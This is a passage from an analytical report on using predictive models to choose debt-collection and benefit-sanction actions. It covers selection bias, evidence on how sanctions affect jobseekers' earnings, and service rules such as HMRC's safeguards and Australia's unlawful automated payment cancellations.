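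Selection can also make a levy look less effective than it is, when collectors save levies for the hardest cases, such as people who have ignored every letter. Which effect is larger will differ between agencies, and may not be clear from the records alone.

Goller and colleagues detected this kind of bias with a placebo test. They checked whether people who joined a programme in 2010 had already worked more than others in the year after the end of 2007. A programme cannot affect employment before it starts, so any difference must come from who joined. For the three programmes in their simulation, the differences were at most 2.3 days and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But men who later joined a fourth programme, training inside a company, had already worked 14.9 days more than non-participants, and women 9.0 days more. Companies had a say in whom they took, and probably noticed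 things that the database did not record. Goller and colleagues therefore left out company training. Otherwise, their model might have recommended it to many people because companies had picked the most employable candidates.

A debt agency could run the same check by comparing how much people paid before any levy. Finding no difference would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a client's finances can change between those payments and the levy, and the collector may know about a change that the database doesn't record.

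### The protected clients missing from the data

Selection by service rules causes a different problem. If an agency has spared ill people from levies, its records contain few levies on ill people and few cases of the harm that would follow. A model trained on those records has to extrapolate from levies on other people.

The figure of 0.40 for client D could easily be such an extrapolation. For clients A, B and C, a levy recovers about 0.22 more than a plan on average. A model trained on no examples of levies against clients like D might add this difference to D's 0.20 under a plan and predict 0.42. If the true figure were 0.10, the plan would be the better choice even for an agency that cared only about money. The agency's records would contain no evidence against the prediction, because it has never tried a levy on such a client.

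*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes structural from practical failures of overlap. In a structural failure, certain clients could never have received the action. For example, according to *5.19.4 Enforcement Action* (2024), part of the IRS staff manual, the agency does not levy anyone for an unpaid penalty for lacking health insurance, and its software automatically leaves these balances out of levy notices. More records would therefore not help estimate what such levies would recover.

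In a practical failure, the action is possible but rare. Most protection for vulnerable clients is probably of this kind, because it depends on a collector noticing that somebody is ill. The few ill people who receive levies may be those whose illness nobody noticed, and they could differ from the rest. Small samples also create gaps in the data by chance. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) describes a model in this position as essentially "guessing" outcomes for patients unlike any in its training data.

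The problem is especially hard to solve when written rules allow no exceptions. Many different models then fit the data equally well, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*. One of their worked examples is easy to adapt to debt collection.

Suppose an agency levies only debtors who have both a job and savings, and offers everyone else a payment plan. Plans recover 0.20 from people with neither, 0.40 from people with only a job and 0.35 from people with only savings. Levies recover 0.70 from people with both. Assume that, for each action, a job and savings each add a fixed amount to recovery. A plan would then recover 0.40 + 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.55 from people with both. The agency can therefore estimate that levies recover 0.15 more from these people than plans would.

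It cannot do the same for levies on people with neither a job nor savings. A job and savings might each add 0.05 to what a levy recovers, in which case a levy on somebody with neither would recover 0.60. They might instead add 0.30 each, in which case it would recover 0.10. Both possibilities match the records perfectly. Under this assumption, the agency can use the data to decide whether to stop levying the people it levies now, but not to justify levying anyone new. This asymmetry is one reason to use learning methods that stay close to current practice.

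### What causal estimation can and cannot repair

Reweighting, as in the Lyft coupon study, can correct some of these errors. In the example of 1,000 levies, the agency was nine times as likely to levy a client with funds as one without. If its database records who had funds before the levy, an analyst can count each case without funds nine times to give the two groups equal weight. The estimate then falls from 0.73 to the correct 0.45.

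This works because the records contain 100 levies on people without funds. If they contained only two, each would have to represent hundreds of people. If one of those two people happened to come into money and paid 0.80, the estimate for the whole population would rise to about 0.63, and the levy would again look better than the plan. If the records contained no such levies, there would be no cases to reweight.

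If collectors relied on facts that the database lacks, the obvious remedy is to record them, but Koo and colleagues note that this has a drawback. The more precisely a model describes clients, the less likely it is that similar clients received different actions. An agency that starts recording illness can stop confusing ill debtors with healthy ones who ignore letters, but it may then find that it has almost no levies on ill debtors to learn from.

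Analysts often respond by trimming, or leaving out clients for whom the data are too thin. This makes the estimates more reliable, but they apply only to the remaining clients. Goller and colleagues, for instance, studied only people aged 25 to 54, partly because German job centres had different assignment rules for younger and older people, so their results don't show what would help a 22-year-old. Trimming is harmless if the agency doesn't use the model for the clients who were left out. An agency that trims its training data and then runs the model on everybody still gets unreliable recommendations for those clients, but the problem is harder to see.

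Koo and colleagues keep those clients and calculate a range instead of a single estimate. They assume a limit on how fast outcomes can change as cases become less similar to those with good data. Suppose levies recover 0.45 from the best-documented clients who resemble D, that D is three steps away from them on some scale of similarity, and that recovery can change by at most 0.10 per step. A levy on D would then recover between 0.15 and 0.75. A plan recovers 0.20, so either action could recover more.

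The width of the range depends on the limit of 0.10 per step, which the analyst has to choose and cannot check against the missing data. Koo and colleagues also designed their method for changes in the amount of an exposure, such as a dose, so an agency would have to adapt it to a choice between a letter and a levy. But the method's caution can matter in practice, as it did when they studied pesticide exposure among women in California. They reached different conclusions with a standard analysis and with their own about whether a poorly documented reduction in exposure would affect the risk of high blood pressure.

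Better estimates do not help where a levy really does recover the most. Even if an analyst removed every bias and arrived at exactly the figures in the table of four debtors, the model would still recommend a levy for D, because the reward does not include the levy's effect on D's health or ability to pay rent.

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden reasons because chance decides which action each client gets. The method of Whitehouse and colleagues works even when an experiment gradually reduces the use of actions that seem to do badly, but each action must keep some chance of selection. An agency could not give ill clients even a small random chance of a levy without breaking the rules that protect them. It could instead offer payment plans to a random selection of the clients it would otherwise have levied. That would measure how much its current levies add, but the agency would still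 know almost nothing about the effect of levies on the people it has always spared.

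## What sanctions and forced collection do to the people who receive them

Agencies can't experiment on the clients they protect from tough actions, so most evidence about those actions comes from clients who already receive them. The evidence is richest for benefit sanctions because researchers can link benefit records to later wages. Sanctions often get people off benefits sooner, as a ranking by effectiveness assumes, but their later outcomes are less encouraging.

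### Leaving benefits sooner, sometimes without a job

Arni, Lalive and van Ours (2009), in *How Effective are Unemployment Benefit Sanctions?*, followed 23,961 spells of unemployment in Switzerland that began between August 1998 and July 1999. The jobseekers were 30 to 55 years old and had all entered unemployment from a job. When a jobseeker seemed to have broken a condition of their benefit, for instance by skipping a training programme, the authorities sent a warning letter and allowed about two weeks for an explanation. If the authorities rejected it, they stopped the whole benefit, typically for up to 60 working days. Anyone who took a job after the warning avoided the penalty. About 20% of the jobseekers received a warning and 8% a sanction.

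People who receive warnings may have had worse prospects all along, so Arni and colleagues used exact dates to isolate the effect of the letters. Lasting differences between people affect their chances both before and after a letter arrives, but the letter can only affect them afterwards. With this method, the researchers estimated that a warning raised the rate at which people found jobs by 17%, and that the sanction itself raised it by another 16%. Two earlier Dutch studies had found that sanctions doubled the rate, but they lacked data on warnings, so their estimates may include part of the warning's effect.

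The rate of leaving benefits without a job rose much more, by 89% after a warning and a further 67% after a sanction. Arni and colleagues give the combined increase as 116%, but the two figures compound to 216%, so the rate more than tripled. Few people left this way to begin with, and many of them later went back to work. In a simulation of people who had received warnings, sanctions raised the share who left unemployment and earned something in the next two years from 87.7% to 89.3%, and the share who left and earned nothing in that time from 6.8% to 10.9%. So for each extra person with earnings, more than two extra people had none, and all of them would count as successes under a reward for benefit exits.

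Even the estimated effect of sanctions on how quickly people leave unemployment can depend on what else the analysis accounts for. In *Carrots & Sticks*, a preliminary analysis of a later Swiss sample, Arni, Lalive and van den Berg (2013) first estimated that sanctions raised men's rate of leaving unemployment by about 6%. When they also accounted for training and other support the men received, they estimated that sanctions lowered it by about 10%.

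The British government's own results were worse than the Swiss ones. The Department for Work and Pensions' *The Impact of Benefit Sanctions on Employment Outcomes* reported that sanctions shortened Universal Credit claims because more people left the benefit with no recorded earnings. Fewer moved into payroll jobs, and those who did earned less. Benefits and Work, an advice site hostile to sanctions, puts the reduction in claim length at 8% in its article *newly published secret sanctions report shows sanctions don't work*. Payroll records miss self-employment, so some of those with no recorded earnings may have been working. The British and Swiss results may differ because the Swiss jobseekers had all worked recently, while Universal Credit also covers people who have been out of work for years.

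A wider review, *Work-first interventions* (Saenz de Juano Ribes, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), also found mixed results. It covered 61 studies from high-income countries, published between 2018 and 2024, all with a comparison group. Monitoring backed by sanctions significantly increased the chance of employment in 37% of results, had no significant effect in 47% and reduced it in 16%. It significantly shortened unemployment in 39% of results. In these percentages, a small effect counts as much as a large one.

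The review also warns that shorter unemployment doesn't always mean more employment. It cites a 2023 study by De Brouwer and colleagues, in which long-term unemployed people left unemployment sooner mainly because more of them moved onto disability insurance. An unemployment agency could record that as a success even though another part of the government was now paying their benefits.

### Lower pay and shorter jobs

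In the 2009 Swiss study, the jobs that sanctioned people found a month sooner were usually worse than the ones they would have found later. A sanction raised the rate at which people left their first job by 15%, although warnings had no detectable effect on job stability. In the study's simulation, average earnings over the two years after unemployment were 71,944 francs with a sanction and 78,113 without.

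People left unemployment 33 days earlier under the sanction, which made up for about half of this loss. The net loss was about 30 days' pay. That figure excludes the benefit the sanction took away, so the client's total loss was larger.

Arni and colleagues suggest that a warning makes people search harder for the jobs they already want, while losing their benefit makes them accept temporary or part-time work as well. This would explain why only actual sanctions led people into jobs that ended sooner. Some people may then have stayed in a worse job because they couldn't find a better one, or returned to unemployment when it ended.

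The earnings losses from sanctions last beyond two years. *Treatment versus regime effects of carrots and sticks* (Arni, van den Berg and Lalive, 2017) analysed 131,037 spells of unemployment among Swiss men between 2000 and 2005. A sanction lowered average earnings over the three and a half years after unemployment by 348 francs a month, or about 10%. Training and job-search assistance raised earnings by about 160 francs a month. The comparison accounts for five years of past earnings, but it could still be wrong if caseworkers sanctioned men whose prospects had worsened for reasons missing from the records.

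The pattern is similar in other countries, though not in every study. The National Audit Office's *Audit insights Benefit Sanctions* (2017) summarised foreign evidence that people who were sanctioned moved into work faster, but that the work could be short-lived and lead to lower wages. In the 2026 review, a third of the wage results for monitoring with sanctions were significantly negative, while half of those for assistance without sanctions were significantly positive.

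### Receiving a sanction and living under a strict regime

The Department for Work and Pensions had held back its evaluation for years. Civil Service World's *Long-suppressed DWP report shows benefits sanctions 'slow progress into work'* reported the department's view that the study would mislead because it left out the deterrent effect of sanctions. The objection has some force, because studies of sanctioned people measure only the effect on those people. Under a strict regime, people who are never sanctioned may also search harder or accept worse jobs because they could lose their benefit.

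Researchers can measure both effects in Swiss job centres because the centres apply the same national law with very different strictness. In the 2017 study, Arni and colleagues estimated the probability that each office and caseworker would impose a sanction or a compulsory work placement within two years if no client left first. The average was 53%, but only 19% of jobseekers received such a measure as their first intervention, since many left before then.

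Clients of an office that was 10 percentage points stricter on this scale left unemployment at a rate about 2.5% higher, but then earned about 105 francs a month less, or roughly 3%. This loss is smaller than the loss from receiving a sanction, but it falls on every client of the office.

The 2009 study makes a better case for strictness. It estimated what would happen if lax offices had to warn people more often, up to one standard deviation above the average. Jobseekers would leave unemployment about 10 days sooner and lose a net four days' pay, compared with 30 days' pay for people who were sanctioned. Arni, Lalive and van Ours therefore suggested closer monitoring with smaller penalties. Their estimate rests on differences between only 52 offices, and the effect on job finding was weakly significant. It supports the British department's point that deterrence shortens claims, but also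 suggests that it lowers the pay of people who are never sanctioned.

A caseworker can also be strict in manner. In *Unemployed and their caseworkers*, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2010) matched similar Swiss jobseekers whose caseworkers valued a cooperative and harmonious relationship to different degrees. Those with less cooperative caseworkers were more likely to be in work in the short and medium term. This counts in favour of caseworkers who are willing to overrule their clients, for instance by assigning a job or programme without consent.

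The 2017 study used a survey of Swiss caseworkers and found a correlation of only 0.13 between a caseworker's style and how important she considered restrictive measures. Many caseworkers evidently make demands on clients without being especially keen to cut their benefits, so the study isn't necessarily evidence in favour of sanctions.

Many Austrian employment offices assign jobseekers to caseworkers by month of birth, which makes the caseworkers easier to compare fairly. Ziegler (2025), in *How Do Caseworkers Affect Job Search Outcomes?*, studied 562 caseworkers and 569,314 unemployment spells from 2002 to 2019. A caseworker one standard deviation better than average gave clients six more days of employment in the first year and about 2% higher earnings.

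Clients whose caseworkers imposed more sanctions worked fewer days, and the jobs they found were no better. Ziegler cautions that the sanctions may not be the cause, since caseworkers who sanction often may differ in other ways. The most successful caseworkers referred their clients to more vacancies. Ziegler also cites a 2019 study by Arni and Schiprowski in which strict Swiss caseworkers got people into work faster, but into jobs that ended sooner.

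### Why occasional sanctions are a poor guide to blanket ones

None of these studies covers an agency that sanctions everybody. The largest change that the 2017 study simulated was half a standard deviation, or about 11 percentage points of strictness. There is also a reason to expect a different result from blanket use, which a simple model in that study helps to explain. Suppose a rule requires a certain amount of job search, and caseworkers catch and sanction a share p of the people who fall short:

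chance of a sanction = p for somebody who searches too little, and 0 for somebody who searches enough

An office with p = 0 issues no sanctions, but an office that would catch every breach may also issue none, because all its clients obey the rule. The number of sanctions an agency records is therefore a poor measure of how strict it is.

In the same model, if a sanction costs 1,000 francs and p is 0.5, a jobseeker avoids an expected loss of 500 francs by starting to search enough. But if software recommends a sanction for everyone and staff act on half of the recommendations at random, a diligent jobseeker faces the same expected loss as one who does nothing, so she gains nothing by complying. An agency that followed a blanket recommendation would lose the deterrent effect that is supposed to justify sanctions.

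Sanctioning every client would also affect people who cannot respond as past recipients did. Someone who has ignored vacancies can start applying, but someone who already applies for every suitable job can do little more. If thousands of people in one town lost their benefits at once, they would also compete for the same jobs. Comparing sanctioned with unsanctioned people in that town could then make sanctions look effective even if the number of people in work hardly changed.

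### Health, hardship and vulnerable clients

Researchers have studied how sanctions affect work much more than how they affect health and hardship. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Benefit sanctions evaluation context note, 6 April 2023* (2023), a parliamentary committee had asked it to assess how sanctions affect claimants' financial and personal wellbeing. The government accepted the recommendation but promised only to study entry into work and later earnings. Dr Pattaro of the University of Glasgow, who led a review of the international evidence, told a House of Commons committee that her team still hoped to get the department's data to study health effects.

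Little new official evidence has appeared since then. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Leicester asks about benefit sanctions* (2025) records that a bishop asked ministers for a recent assessment of whether sanctions help people into lasting work. The minister pointed to the draft report of April 2023.

Of the studies in the 2026 review, 27% measured wellbeing, and evaluations of monitoring and sanctions collected less such evidence than evaluations of assistance. Saenz de Juano Ribes and colleagues found that assistance was the type of measure most likely to improve wellbeing, while sanctions more often had negative or insignificant results. An insignificant result isn't evidence that sanctions are harmless, particularly if the study was too small to detect a rise in illness or missed rent.

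Averages can also hide what happens to vulnerable people. The review concludes that sanctions alone can be counterproductive for older people, disabled people and those with complex needs, and that tailored help can substantially improve disabled people's chances of work. But there is little evidence on how sanctions affect these groups, because agencies mostly offer supportive programmes to people with limited capacity to work. The Swiss studies cannot fill this gap, because Swiss unemployment insurance covers only people whom the authorities consider employable, and everyone in the 2009 sample had earned wages within the previous year.

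Differences between groups don't always mean greater harm. In the preliminary Swiss analysis, sanctions and compulsory work placements lowered women's later earnings by about 125 francs a month, less than half the loss for men. Women left unemployment faster under strict offices, with no clear loss of earnings. In Austria, Ziegler found that differences between caseworkers mattered about three times as much for foreign jobseekers as for Austrians. A caseworker one standard deviation better than average increased foreign clients' time in work by about 23 days in the first year.

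### What carries over to levies and wage garnishment

There is less evidence on forced debt collection. The debt-collection studies described so far mostly measure how much the collector recovered, not how the debtors fared. Sanctions are the closest comparison, but they differ from levies in ways that could make a levy better or worse for the client than a sanction.

A levy has one advantage over a sanction, because the money it takes reduces the person's debt. If the agency takes $900 from a debtor's account, she owes $900 less and may save on interest. The harm comes mainly from the timing. If she had $1,000 in the bank and $700 in rent due the next day, she is now $600 short.

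Wage garnishment, which takes part of each paycheck, also reduces the incentive to work. Suppose a debtor's job pays $1,600 a month after tax, $400 more than she would get on benefits. If garnishment takes 15% of her pay, or $240, she gains only $160 a month by working. Some people in this position might work fewer hours, change employers or leave formal work, and the agency would then lose later payments. Sanctions make unemployment less attractive, so the Swiss finding that they speed up job finding is no reason to expect garnishment to keep people in work.

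Levies and garnishment also reveal the debt to other people. Wage garnishment has to involve the debtor's employer, whereas Swiss caseworkers don't tell prospective employers about a sanction. When the Australian Taxation Office sends a garnishee notice to a building company's customer, the customer learns that the company hasn't paid its tax and may hire somebody else for the next job.

Deterrence probably matters in debt collection as well. Some debtors pay after a letter because they expect a levy to follow, and the agency credits their payments to the letter. If the agency levied everyone immediately, it would collect some of this money by force and never learn who would have paid without a levy.

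### Recommendations matched to jobseekers' mistaken beliefs

Milder measures can also have poor results. In Austria, clients of caseworkers who often assigned training worked less and earned less. But in the 2026 review, assistance without sanctions had a better overall record, with significant employment gains in 64% of results and significant losses in 15%. Assistance combined with sanctions showed gains in 58% and no significant losses, though only four studies measured this.

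Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026, *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*) tested whether a model could choose between two mild measures, in a randomised experiment on 52,465 jobseekers with France Travail, the French public employment service. Earlier surveys had identified a large group of pessimists, who underestimated their chances of finding work, saw little point in searching harder and were willing to accept low wages. The researchers trained the model on those surveys to predict which jobseekers in the trial were pessimists.

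Some jobseekers received a standard recommendation to consider occupations close to their preferred one. For pessimists, the researchers also designed a motivational message that encouraged them to search harder and apply for better-paid jobs in the occupations they already had in mind. It included information about how much other jobseekers searched and what wages were realistic.

The motivational message increased job search by 0.9 hours a week and raised the lowest wage that people would accept by 1.9%. It made people who had been searching little 2.9 percentage points more likely to find work, and people with low wage expectations 5.3 percentage points more likely to get a job that paid more than their original minimum. Sanctions, by contrast, seem to speed up job finding partly by making people accept lower pay.

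The trial did not include sanctions, so it can't show whether they work better than recommendations. Some gains did not depend on the matching. Pessimists mostly ignored the occupations in the standard recommendation, but it still led them to apply for more jobs and improved their chances of finding work, though more of them ended up on fixed-term contracts. People with accurate or favourable beliefs sent 11% more applications after the standard recommendation but had no measurable gain in employment.

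Matching advice to the person may matter more when the advice is about pay. Crépon and colleagues cite a German trial in which wage information made jobseekers hold out for higher pay and take longer to find work. Crépon's team gave this kind of information to people whom the model identified as pessimists.

### What the reward would count

The choice of reward can determine which of these measures looks best. The 2017 Swiss study simulated three changes, each moving the use of supportive and restrictive measures by half a standard deviation. Restrictive measures were sanctions and compulsory work placements.

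| Change | Cost to unemployment insurance, per jobseeker | Later earnings |
|---|---|---|
| More support and more restriction | 2,372 francs lower | About 1% higher |
| More restriction, less support | 168 francs lower | 6.1% lower |
| More support, less restriction | 535 francs higher | 5.7% higher |

The combined approach looks good on both measures for the men in this study, but in the preliminary results for women, it appeared to prolong unemployment.

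If an agency had to choose between the other two, a reward based on cost would favour restriction, which costs 703 francs less per jobseeker. The difference in earnings is about 12%, or some 15,000 francs over three and a half years for men earning a little over 3,000 francs a month.

The next table applies the same comparison to two simple rewards, money recovered from debtors and exits from unemployment benefit.

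| What happens to the client | Reward for money recovered | Reward for benefit exits |
|---|---|---|
| A levy pays off part of the debt | Counts it | Does not apply |
| Finds a job | Misses it, unless debt payments rise | Counts it |
| Leaves benefits with no job | Misses it | Counts it as a success |
| Moves to disability benefits | Misses it | Counts it as a success |
| Earns less in the next job | Misses it, unless debt payments fall | Misses it |
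| Loses the new job and claims again | Misses it, unless debt payments fall | Misses it, unless the agency subtracts repeat claims |
| Cannot pay for rent or food | Misses it | Misses it |
| Becomes ill | Misses it | Misses it |
| Pays or finds work to avoid a tough action | Counts it, but credits a milder action | Counts it, but credits a milder action or none |

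## The service rules that a blanket recommendation breaks

If a model's reward counts only recovered money or exits from benefits, the agency's service rules have to protect clients. Cao and Zhu don't name the rules that their model's recommendations broke, but other agencies publish their rules, and most of these rules fall into five kinds. Software can check some kinds with a yes/no test, but others need a person's judgement.

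| Kind of rule | Example | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal precondition | HMRC may take money from a bank account only if the debt is over £1,000 and the time for appeals has passed | Yes |
| Order of escalation | An Australian jobseeker loses one week's payment, then two weeks', before a cancellation | Yes, if the agency records every step |
| Protected income or hardship | HMRC must leave £5,000 in the debtor's accounts; the IRS must release a levy that causes economic hardship | Yes for a fixed amount, but hardship needs judgement |
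| Individual circumstances | An Australian official must consider whether cancelling a payment is appropriate for this jobseeker | No, it needs judgement |
| Proportionality | An action should not cost or harm too much for the size of the debt | No, though a fixed limit can replace part of the judgement |

### Taking tax debts from British bank accounts

Direct Recovery of Debts, HMRC's power to take tax debts from bank accounts, involves all five kinds. According to HMRC's *Issue Briefing*, the debt must exceed £1,000, the time for appeals must have passed, and the debtor must have ignored repeated attempts at contact. HMRC's agents visit every individual debtor, but not usually companies, before HMRC considers taking the money. HMRC then has the bank put a hold on the money, and the debtor has 30 days to object. If HMRC rejects the objection, the debtor can appeal to a county court on grounds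 that include hardship.

Software could check most of these conditions from dates and amounts, much as New York's tax system checks for a warrant before a levy. The £5,000 minimum is also easy to check, and it changes how much a levy can recover:

most that HMRC can take = the smaller of the debt and (total balance − £5,000), or nothing if the balance is £5,000 or less

A debtor who owes £10,000 and has £6,000 in the bank would lose at most £1,000, or 10% of the debt. A model that ignored the minimum could count the whole balance and predict a recovery of 60%. It would then recommend an action that threatens the debtor's household budget and raises much less than expected.

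The hardest condition to check is that the debtor can afford to pay but chooses not to. The visit is partly meant to check this and to identify people who need extra support. According to Solicitors Journal's *Direct recovery of debts*, the signs of vulnerability that HMRC published in 2016 for its staff to consider included disability, temporary illness, personal problems and low literacy or numeracy. HMRC stops the recovery when it identifies a vulnerable person, but it can resume if the debtor doesn't engage with the support team. A debtor who qualified for protection because of illness could therefore lose it by being too ill to respond.

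HMRC has used the power very rarely. Which?'s *HMRC restarts taking tax debts from bank accounts* reports that HMRC considered more than 22,000 taxpayers for it between April 2016 and December 2018 but used it 19 times, recovering £361,678. If a model had recommended this action for all of them, its recommendation would not have matched what HMRC's staff did in more than 99.9% of cases. The figures don't show how many people the rules protected, because many of the others may have paid once they knew HMRC might take the money.

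In June 2026, HMRC proposed a cheaper version for small debts, which would automatically take monthly instalments from the accounts of people who persistently don't respond. It would probably apply to debts of no more than £10,000. Around 4.8 million people and companies have small tax debts, averaging about £830 each. HMRC considers court action and the seizure of goods disproportionate for such debts, largely because of the cost.

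Proportionality in this sense concerns the agency's budget as well as the debtor's welfare. Automation can make an action cheap enough to be proportionate for small debts without making it any gentler on the debtor. Instalments should still be easier to bear than a lump sum, and HMRC says it would set them at affordable levels. A limit on the size of the debt gives less protection. The Dutch government limits its automatic seizures to debts of up to €1,500, but it can take the money from an authorised overdraft, which leaves the debtor owing the bank.

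Under HMRC's proposal, trained staff would review any case with signs that the debtor needs support. This can only help people whose difficulties HMRC knows about. In its response to HMRC, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group accepts that proportionate collection is reasonable when people have ignored repeated contact, but warns against weakening safeguards because taxpayers on low incomes are among those most likely to be affected. According to HMRC's *Tackling lower value tax debts*, the government will develop a code of practice on safeguards and affordability before it publishes draft legislation in 2027.

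### American filters for people on low incomes

The IRS uses an income limit to avoid judging hardship case by case. Its Federal Payment Levy Program can automatically take 15% of a debtor's monthly Social Security benefit. Since 2011, the IRS has screened out from the program recipients whose income is at or below 250% of the federal poverty guideline, or $39,125 for a single person in 2025.

This filter needs no caseworker, so the IRS can apply it to every record. But it doesn't account for expenses or savings. A retired woman with an income of $42,000 and nursing costs of $25,000 is above the limit, while a man with an income of $35,000 and a large savings account is below it. The filter also covers only the automatic programme, so IRS staff can still issue levies themselves.

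Federal law offers broader protection, but somebody has to judge whether it applies. The IRS must release a levy that leaves a person unable to pay reasonable basic living expenses. In *Vinatieri v. Commissioner* (2009), the US Tax Court heard the case of a woman whose monthly income and expenses were both $800. The IRS accepted that a levy would cause hardship but planned to go ahead because she had not filed some tax returns. The court ruled against the IRS because the agency would have had to release the levy as soon as it issued it.

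Some hardship exemptions are much narrower. A document in Australia's Federal Register of Legislation (2025) describes one for jobseekers who are serving a period without payment for persistent failures. The exemption can end the period early, but only if the period would cause severe financial hardship and the person is incapable of doing any of the activities that would otherwise end it. An official therefore has to judge both the person's finances and their capacity.

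### Why milder measures come first

Many escalation rules follow the reasoning in Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book about how governments should enforce rules on businesses. In the late 1990s, the ATO drew on it for its approach to taxpayers.

Ayres and Braithwaite observe that people break rules for different reasons, and that an official usually can't tell at first which reason applies. Some people would comply if somebody explained what to do. Others compare the cost of complying with the risk of a penalty. An agency that punishes everyone antagonizes the first group, while one that only persuades lets the second group take advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend starting with persuasion, using tougher measures against people who refuse, and easing off once those people cooperate. They draw the measures as a pyramid with persuasion at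 its broad base, because most cases should end there.

In debt collection, the early steps also give the agency information. A debtor who answers a letter may explain that a customer has gone bankrupt, or offer to pay in three months. An agency that starts with a levy misses that information and looks less fair, since people are more willing to accept a tough measure after a milder one has failed.

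The theory works less well for vulnerable clients, because a client who doesn't reply could as easily be ill as refusing. An agency that treats every unanswered letter as a refusal will use its toughest measures on some of the people least able to respond. Escalation can also be too slow. A failing company, for instance, may spend its remaining money while the tax office is still sending letters. In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argue that working up the pyramid step by step may be wrong when the potential harm is serious, and that clients respond to many things besides the regulator's last action.

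### The Australian payments that software cancelled unlawfully

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how Australia's framework, which began in 2018, applies an escalation ladder to jobseekers. A jobseeker who misses an appointment without a valid reason gets a demerit. After three demerits, her job-search contractor interviews her about whether she can meet her requirements. After five, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, makes its own assessment.

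If Services Australia finds her capable, she loses one week's payment for her next failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the one after that. A third leads to cancellation, and she must then reapply and go four weeks without payment. This sequence has exceptions, and refusing a suitable job can bring a financial penalty even if she has no demerits.

Until April 2022, the law required officials to impose the penalty if a jobseeker had no reasonable excuse. An amendment then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to decide whether the penalty was appropriate. Somebody who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day, for example, might keep her payment. But nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse for the third failure. Officials never considered whether the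 penalty was appropriate, and 964 people unlawfully lost their payments between April 2022 and July 2024.

There is no evidence that this software ranked actions by effectiveness. It applied a fixed rule. The result still resembles the one Cao and Zhu reported, because the software gave the toughest action to everyone who reached that point and left out a service rule meant to spare some of them.

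The mistake arose because people made assumptions about what their colleagues knew. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the compliance rules, believed the amendment only brought the law into line with existing practice. Its policy team assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the amendment. Services Australia noticed the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to discuss the changes. It raised no further concerns after DEWR said existing processes would stay the same.

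DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* cites an Act, a legal instrument and a guide for officials as the sources of the cancellation rules. The agencies updated the instrument to reflect the new discretion, but not their other policies and processes, so a programmer who built a model's rules from the guide would probably have copied the old law.

Both agencies had quality checks, but the Ombudsman thought they were unlikely to catch the mistake because the people running them also assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful. Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising on another matter. DEWR received their draft advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman criticised DEWR for leaving jobseekers to bear the risk in the meantime. A Deloitte review completed in June 2025 found more broadly that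 the software's logic did not match the framework's policy and legislation.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined who lost their payments. First Nations people made up 46% of this group, but an average of 16% of people using the same employment services. About a quarter of those who lost payments had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or a drug dependency. For these people, even a simple yes/no test could have stopped the automatic cancellation and sent the case to an official.

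Such a test would have missed many others. Between July and September 2024, 61% of Services Australia's findings that a jobseeker was not capable of meeting their requirements were due to newly disclosed information. In the cases the Ombudsman examined, the outcome depended most on how well jobseekers could speak up for themselves and how willing they were to tell a stranger about their lives. The duty to consider individual circumstances therefore includes asking about them, which a model that only reads the database cannot do.

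DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025, it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, so by its own assessment, proper consideration would have changed the outcome in most cases. The first 604 people compensated received about $1,445 on average. The Ombudsman found the process unfair because people had to find old records to challenge a refusal and had to claim separately for further losses, such as late-payment penalties.

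### What changed in 2026

In response, the government promised in DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) to bring back human decision-makers, who would consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before reducing or cancelling a payment for missed requirements. In August 2026, DEWR's head, Simon Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that he expected the power behind the 964 cases to stay paused until the first quarter of 2027.

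Two other powers resumed on 26 October 2026. Officials can again cancel payments to people who don't reconnect with employment services within four weeks, and suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work. Before restarting them, DEWR removed all recorded failures and lifted existing suspensions. It also made the software use the correct dates when calculating the four weeks. Jobseekers now get five business days to give a reason or re-engage before a suspension.

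The reconnection rule affects far more people than the rule behind the 964 cases. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, counts more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause. The centre says DEWR has not adequately shown how it will prevent unlawful decisions. Although the centre campaigns against these penalties, its complaint deserves an answer, given the record. *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (The Point, 2026) reports that welfare groups had urged the government not to restart the cancellations.

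One safeguard, the Digital Protections Framework, is still missing. The 2022 amendments required DEWR to write one that covers issues such as natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias. DEWR consulted on a draft in September 2026, more than four years later, and was still considering the feedback in late October. That month, it also began inviting people to claim compensation, including for non-financial losses.

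### Garnishee notices at the Adelaide tax office

People can also overuse tough actions without software. In April 2018, a current and a former ATO officer alleged on the television programme *Four Corners* that the ATO had directed staff at the end of the 2016–17 financial year to issue enduring garnishee notices in every case, as a "cash grab". An enduring notice repeatedly diverts money owed to a taxpayer, generally for three months, whereas a point-in-time notice does so once. Losing some of its income for three months could cause a small business to miss wage or rent payments.

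The Inspector-General of Taxation's *Review into the Australian Taxation Office's use of Garnishee Notices* (2019) did not uphold this allegation, or another that managers set personal targets for the amount of debt collected. Investigators visited four offices, interviewed staff at all levels and analysed more than 130 complaints from small businesses. They found that some staff had used enduring notices inappropriately, particularly in Adelaide, where the problem lasted almost three months. Managers dealt with it when they learned of it.

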